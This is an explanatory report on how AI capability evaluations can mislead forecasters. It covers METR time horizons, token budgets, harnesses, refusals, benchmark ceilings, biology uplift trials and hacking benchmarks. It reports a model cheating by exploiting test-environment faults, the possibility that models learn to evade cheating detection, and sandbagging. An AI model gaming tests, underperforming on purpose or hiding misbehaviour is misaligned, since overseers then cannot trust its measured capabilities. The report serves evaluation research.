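METR scored the longer tasks in its original set on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that pattern continued beyond the measured range, the success rate would be about 47 points lower on a task with 9 kinds than on an equally long task with the average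 number.

Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. This is a good argument about how well models perform, because the messier tasks are closer to real work, but it is weaker as an argument about how fast they are improving. Within METR's task set, messiness lowered performance without visibly slowing progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Witkin's 30% figure must therefore include longer tasks.

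The comparison between messier and tidier tasks is some of the best evidence against a distorted trend, but even the messier half is fairly tidy, and a program graded every task in it. The comparison therefore can't show whether models are improving more slowly at work that no program can grade, which is where training on gradable tasks should distort the trend most.

### Cheating

Some models pass tests by breaking the rules. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task does not allow, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same type of harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

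| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure understates skill if the model could have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success overstates skill if the model could not. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable.

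METR considers none of the three figures robust, and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A forecaster therefore can't use that conclusion as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

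The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, changing the scoring rule moves this model about a year and a half along the trend.

If every generation of models cheated equally often, cheating would mostly shift the level of measured horizons, not their trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate suggests that cheating may be increasing, though one model is weak evidence, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. An increase would distort the trend, because the cheating METR detects counts as failure and lowers measured horizons, while the cheating it misses raises them.

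The size of the second error depends on how well testers can detect misbehaviour. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. METR says it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Cheating can also be a sign of skill. A model that finds and exploits an unexpected fault in its test environment has done something close to hacking. Scoring the attempt as a failure makes sense in a programming test, but a forecaster interested in cyberattacks would want to know how the model did it.

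## Why scores can understate what a system can do

A model's score can understate its skill when testers count a cheating attempt as a failure, stop the model before it has finished, or test a version that declines dangerous requests. Underestimates matter most for inability arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, since these arguments depend on testers having measured the model's best performance.

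### Computing budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt, including those it reads, writes and uses for reasoning. The cap keeps testing affordable, but a model may fail because it ran out of tokens rather than because the task was too hard.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, they reused AISI's earlier results from a partly different set of models.

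All the models had large budgets and a simple harness. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. On the five main benchmarks, models could also submit many answers, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets typical of published tests.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
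|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are uncertain by 10 to 11 points either way. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, which are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

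The software gains are small partly because the typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. AISI does not say whether this is a relative increase (from 40% to 50%, for example) or a rise in percentage points (from 40% to 65%).

Models solved more hacking tasks when their budgets rose beyond 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, models with a 50-million-token budget needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which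 could take it past a capability threshold. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford one.

A capped score is a lower bound because of how success accumulates:

S(t) = share of attempts that succeed using at most t tokens

An attempt that succeeds within 5 million tokens also counts as a success at 50 million, so a model's success rate can't fall as the token limit increases. If the rate is still rising at the cap, the model would have scored higher with more tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

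A model may not have reached its limit even if its score stops rising as its budget grows. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the typical budget. But McFadyen and colleagues calculated that splitting the study's full budget among ten separate attempts would raise the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt from 50% to 78%. A user would still need some way to recognise the good answer.

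The study's other results need the same caution, because crediting a model for any correct answer assumes that someone can tell which answer is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Attackers can often check whether a hacking attempt has worked, but a novice in a laboratory might have to run a whole experiment to find out whether a model's advice was right. Large budgets therefore probably reveal more usable skill in hacking than in biology.

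### How a cap can flatten a trend

Unlike a constant understatement, a fixed cap can distort the trend, because it tends to hold newer models back more. AISI compared the length of tasks with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve them, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human working time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

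Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where newer models would show their advantage. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a cap below 30 million tokens.

Suppose three successive models can complete tasks of one, four and sixteen hours, but a cap in the evaluation keeps them from completing any task longer than two hours. Their measured time horizons would be one, two and two hours. A forecaster would think progress had stopped, although the real horizon had quadrupled twice.

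AISI found a milder version of this effect. On its hacking tasks, the best current models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated earlier using the smaller budget.

Older models' horizons rose less than sevenfold at the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at that budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the horizon's doubling time at 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. These estimates cover only a year of releases on one set of hacking tasks, so they may not hold for other skills.

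The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models gain more from extra tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. They measured how steeply each model's score rose with extra tokens once the model had begun to succeed. The rank correlation between this slope and the model's release date was 0.94 for the hacking puzzles and 0.60 for FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Newer models also gained less than older ones from splitting a token budget among separate attempts. They made better use of one long attempt, mainly on tasks where they could test their own work.

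Testers can detect the problem by plotting the score against the budget. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens before it publishes a time horizon. Outsiders often can't check published scores this way. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### Harnesses

The software around a model can change its score even more than the budget does. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the same set of results. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

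ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

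| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A bigger computing budget doesn't explain the difference between the two headline scores. They come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is more than 35 points at every setting. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

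OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed an even larger increase.

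Astra's 62.7% score shows how it compares with other developers' models under the same minimal conditions, while its 99.9% score shows how well it can do with the memory features it would have in use. The 99.9% score is the relevant one for an inability argument, because an attacker can choose whichever harness works best.

A forecaster measuring progress needs scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain within the Standard harness was 55 points, which is still very large.

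Testing every model in the same harness can still distort a trend. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. If newer models depend on that reasoning more than older ones did, a harness that discards it will understate the newer models' capabilities more. Testers can check for this by running both generations in a harness that keeps the reasoning and in one that discards it.

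Some harnesses also add abilities, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the model itself. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own planning and search programs for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. An attacker could use the same combination, so the combined result is the better guide to danger.

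### Refusals and safeguards

A model that declines a task usually gets the same score as one that tries and fails. If it declines easy and hard tasks equally often, then roughly

score = skill × (1 − refusal rate)

where skill is the share of tasks it could complete if it tried. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but declines half of them. It scores 30%. Its successor can complete 80% but declines nine out of ten, so it scores 8%. The score has fallen by almost three quarters while the skill has grown, and an inability argument based on it would be wrong.

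Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so testers ask developers for versions without them. A model can learn in training to decline requests, and a separate program can also block requests or answers. Turning off the program leaves the trained refusals in place, so testers may need the developer to remove both.

A score measured with safeguards in place indicates how much help an ordinary user could get, while a score measured without them indicates what an attacker might get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. The score without safeguards is especially important for models that anyone can download, because further training can quickly undo some safeguards.

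Testers who have only the public version of a model can report refusals separately and calculate the success rate on the tasks it attempted. This is better than counting every refusal as a failure, but it can still mislead. If the model refuses the most dangerous tasks, its success rate covers only the less dangerous ones. Vague or incomplete answers are even harder to classify, because they might reflect either caution or a lack of knowledge.

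### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is different from evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could still do its best, or it could become more cautious than it would be with a real user. Evidence of evaluation awareness therefore does not show that a model's score is too low.

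Researchers can measure sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks under two conditions, one of which gives it a reason to score badly. If it scored 70% without that reason and 40% with it, the effect would be 30 points. That would show that the model can hold back, but not how often it does so when nobody has given it a reason.

There is no settled figure for how much sandbagging or evaluation awareness lowers scores in real tests of dangerous skills, so forecasters can't correct for either by adding a fixed number of points. It is also unknown whether the effect grows as models improve. If it does, scores would understate how fast models are improving as well as how skilled they are.

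Two checks can make a low score more credible. The first is to compare a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge with what its general ability predicts, since the two are linked. If the score is far lower than predicted, testers should look for the reason. The reason may be harmless, such as the developer having filtered the training data. The second check is to train the model briefly on similar tasks. A large jump in its score after very little training suggests that the model already had much of the skill, but doesn't reveal whether it had been holding back on purpose or had misunderstood what the test required.

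Neither check can rule out sandbagging. The argument that a model lacks a capability is stronger if the model also fails after such training, with a good harness and a generous budget, but it still depends on an assumption about the model's effort that testers can't fully verify.

### Ceilings

A test can't measure improvement beyond its hardest tasks, and even large gains in skill add little to a score that is already near the top. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, the same gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 73% raises a score of 95% to only 98%. Once scores reach 100% and stop rising, a forecaster may mistake the flat line for a slowdown in progress.

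The ARC-AGI-3 results show how scores near the maximum can hide differences. Depending on reasoning effort, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but all were between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Extra effort may still have helped in the Provider Adapter harness, but the score had almost no room to rise.

Some tests of dangerous skills have also reached their ceilings. In his summary of Astra's launch, the programmer Simon Willison reports that it scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A successor could not score higher than Astra on this test, even if it were more skilled. On another test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, so that test can still measure improvement.

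Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but estimating one requires tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's older suite took people 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. If those five are a random sample of long tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% on such tasks would solve all five about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on them is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

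The uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates is mostly on the high side. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. It was therefore unclear whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". METR's update that November added tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

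## Biological weapons risk and the step from question sets to laboratory work

In biology, researchers have tested roughly one generation of models both on written questions and as aids to novices in a physical laboratory. The models, from around mid-2025, include OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They outscored specialists on difficult questions and helped novices outperform specialists on some computer-based tasks, but made no clear difference to how many novices completed a sequence of laboratory work.

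### Factual and troubleshooting questions

Answering questions about facts is the least like building a weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk, and judged that many of WMDP's questions resembled a science quiz. WMDP scores also track general capability closely. LAB-Bench is closer to research work, but in one part of it the model must find an error that the test's developers inserted into a published protocol. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

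In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. Several models matched or beat experts on tests that included WMDP's biology questions and part of LAB-Bench.

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety worked with 57 virologists to develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which was meant to be harder and more practical. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio explained in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a question typically describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely problem. The developers wanted to cover images and know-how that colleagues share but may never publish.

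In April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, compared with 22.1% for the virologists. METR (2026) notes that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in their own subjects.

How large that lead looks depends on the marking. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick every correct one and no others. Guessing therefore earns little, because even four statements allow 15 different answers. But strict marking also magnifies differences in knowledge. Suppose every question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the rest. Then

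score = p^6

The virologists' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging 78% of the statements correctly, and o3's score of 43.8% to judging 87% correctly. By this measure, o3 was clearly better than the virologists but not twice as good.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the developer Reflection, gives the newest scores. It compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions from a version of the VCT released in July 2026. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and virologists scored 21.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the test has changed and the subset leaves out questions with images. However, the best model's lead over virologists has grown. Justen found that o3 scored about twice as high as virologists on the text-only questions of the earlier version, and GLM-5.2 scored about 2.7 times as high on the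 new one. Reflection did not include the best proprietary models, which may score higher.

Reflection's results also weakly suggest that skill with dangerous pathogens might not exactly match skill in general biology. Its own model, Beam, came eighth of 13 on a test of molecular biology and eighth on a test of advanced biological problems, but first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of security concern. However, the pathogen test has only 100 questions, so Beam's score of 61% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the top five models were within one point of one another. Reflection also counted any refusal on this test as a wrong answer, which would lower the ranking of more cautious models.

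In October 2026, Scale AI and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, released a newer question set on chemistry called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. About 30 leading models typically got around 50% right, and the best got about 67%. Scale kept the questions private, which should limit contamination. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model, but a model's own accuracy cannot measure that. FedScoop also gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether 67% is high.

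### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how people performed when they had AI models to help them. They recruited 57 novices with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the VCT. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked on coding tasks under one of these two conditions.

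AI help raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so for success rates p₁ with AI and p₀ without it,

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

From a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 means that accuracy rose to about 18%. That is about three and a half times the baseline, which is still a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the higher figure and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

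On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. Their score doesn't measure how often virologists solve such problems at work, where they can get help and repeat experiments.

The study adds less evidence beyond the benchmark scores than it seems to, because a novice can answer a test question by copying the model's answer. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and the models often scored higher still on their own. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. A model that scores well on a test will almost inevitably help people who take the same test, but they can't grow a cell culture just by copying its answers.

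Novices showed no benefit from AI on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem. They scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. If so, models helped on the other task sets partly by finding information. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions and some models refused to help.

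Models can also do some of the computer work alone. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with software. In one physical test, a model's instructions worked on a laboratory robot. Robots could eventually take over some of the manual work, but one success in a researchers' laboratory does not show what a novice could do with a robot.

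### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. It had 153 participants, while earlier studies of this kind had ten or fewer. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025.

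Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. All participants first received four hours of training in how to use AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

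Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated after the event | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

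The main result depends on only nine successes. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate without AI by the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 gives a plausible range of about 2% to 17% for the true completion rate with AI.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean an increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

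The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks, so it draws on many more successes. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than an outcome fixed in advance. Some other results also suggest that AI helps. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The stages are not independent evidence, though, because anyone who fails at an early stage cannot reach the later ones.

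The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for these users and models. A fivefold improvement on a typical task is well outside the interval, which includes both no effect and a doubling.

This result is evidence against reading VCT scores as a measure of practical help. Hong and colleagues had picked the models partly for their scores on the VCT and similar tests. If outscoring 94% of virologists translated directly into help for novices, the AI group should have done clearly better.

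But the trial compared having AI with not having it, rather than stronger models with weaker ones, so forecasters can't use it to learn whether help increases with benchmark scores. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in August, when most of the sessions were over. Repeating the same tasks with 2026 models would give forecasters a second data point from which to begin estimating a trend.

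The choice of users also matters. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Those who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Novices may also fail to notice bad advice or not know what to ask next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology might benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. An attacker with that background would be more dangerous even without AI, and this trial provides little evidence of how much AI would add.

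### Hands-on skill and other obstacles

Sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons often point to tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. Much of it is manual skill that comes only with practice. A multiple-choice test can cover the results of such practice but can't measure whether someone has the skill. According to Ho and Berg, the planning trials that companies had run by mid-2025 were often text-based and didn't measure it either.

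Hong and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

The results for individual tasks fit less well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on careful technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. Molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA, went much worse, partly because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI sent their first requests for materials sooner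 than the other group, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

Some of the gap between test scores and laboratory results came from model errors on a task that a benchmark could have tested, rather than from a lack of hands-on skill. Such errors could become rarer as models improve. Ho and Berg also think sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles.

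Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and did not require them to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Some tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. A real attacker would therefore face more obstacles than the participants did, although Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. On the other hand, a determined attacker would have more time than the trial's eight weeks and more motivation than a paid volunteer. It is not clear which of these differences matters most, so the trial could overstate or understate how much AI would help in practice.

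### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers for completing the core sequence. (Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.)

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
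|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. It is less certain that they were wrong about how much AI helps, because the ratios in the last column, calculated from the medians, all lie inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the novices most in both groups but expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. This may be chance, since there were only 17 virologists.

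These errors matter for forecasts based on benchmarks because people must use judgment to turn a VCT score into a chance of success in the laboratory. The typical judgment here was about five times too high.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked them to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. They did not expect such a large difference soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat with newer models, rising to 11% by 2030.

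A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, proposed running a similar one about every six months. Developers would still use benchmarks to test each new model, and the trials would check whether the scores still indicate how much practical help a model gives. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

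### How developers rated their models

Developers have had to rate their models without waiting for laboratory trials. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The company called this a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that level of risk. OpenAI also gave a model a "High" biological rating as a precaution in 2025.

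Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI could let an amateur make a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests made the risk plausible and better evidence would require harder experiments. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Outsiders could often learn even less from the other tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of participants who had only the internet, which was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Anthropic published neither the marking scheme nor the highest possible score, so readers can't tell what the threshold means. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field, but Ho and Berg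 doubt that it explains why companies leave out details as harmless as the range of a scale.

In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had reached the first of its two chemical and biological thresholds but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. Hong and colleagues' trial does not contradict the first conclusion, because it tested older models. It has little bearing on the second, because the results of novices repeating known procedures show almost nothing about whether experts could design something new.

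Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, although Beam scored 52% on the text-only VCT, about two and a half times the virologists' 21.1%. The rating means that the model does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A new model that only matches its rivals can therefore be rated "Limited" even if they all score highly. Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can help people do, while Reflection's rating concerns how much releasing the model adds to the existing threat, so the two do not measure danger on the same scale.

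## Cyberattack skill in exercises and on real systems

There is much more real-world evidence about hacking than about biological weapons, because AI systems have already broken into real computer systems. Researchers have also tested several generations of models on the same exercises, so they can compare rising scores with what happened on real systems over the same period.

### From puzzles to live software

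Tests of hacking skill differ mainly in how much of a real attack they include.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What the test usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag | Linking many steps together |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Trigger a flaw that developers have already found and fixed in real software | Discovering the flaw |
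| Simulated network, or cyber range | Work through a copy of an organisation's network to reach a set goal | People who use and defend the network |
| Live software | Reach a set goal on a real system with no planted flaw | People who notice the attack and respond |

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests a narrow skill, whereas a real operation chains many different tasks together, as Irregular points out in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*.

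*CyberGym* tests models on 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives the code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that models have saturated this version of the test and that it covers only part of what security teams need. *BountyBench* (2025) measures the importance of flaws as well as the pass rate, using bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay people for reporting flaws. Its 40 tasks had bounties of between $10 and $30,485.

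Scores on known flaws can reflect memory as well as skill, because descriptions and fixes are often public. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench but scored 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. Testers could find out by running a model trained before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, the newer flaws are harder.

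Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the progress. Irregular keeps some of its challenges private, and its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models can now solve some that earlier models could not.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a repeatable benchmark, released in June 2026, that uses real systems. Each challenge asks a model to attack a real system, such as a phone, database or network, that keeps its usual defences where possible. Irregular sets the system, goal and starting conditions in advance, but doesn't plant flaws or suggest a route. A hidden flag confirms that the model has reached the goal.

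Nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is if it has no planted flaw. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how closely other people have examined the code, and sorts the challenges into four bands from Easy to Elite. It then compares these estimates with the models' results, giving separate credit for partial progress. Any one estimate could be badly wrong, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set of challenges.

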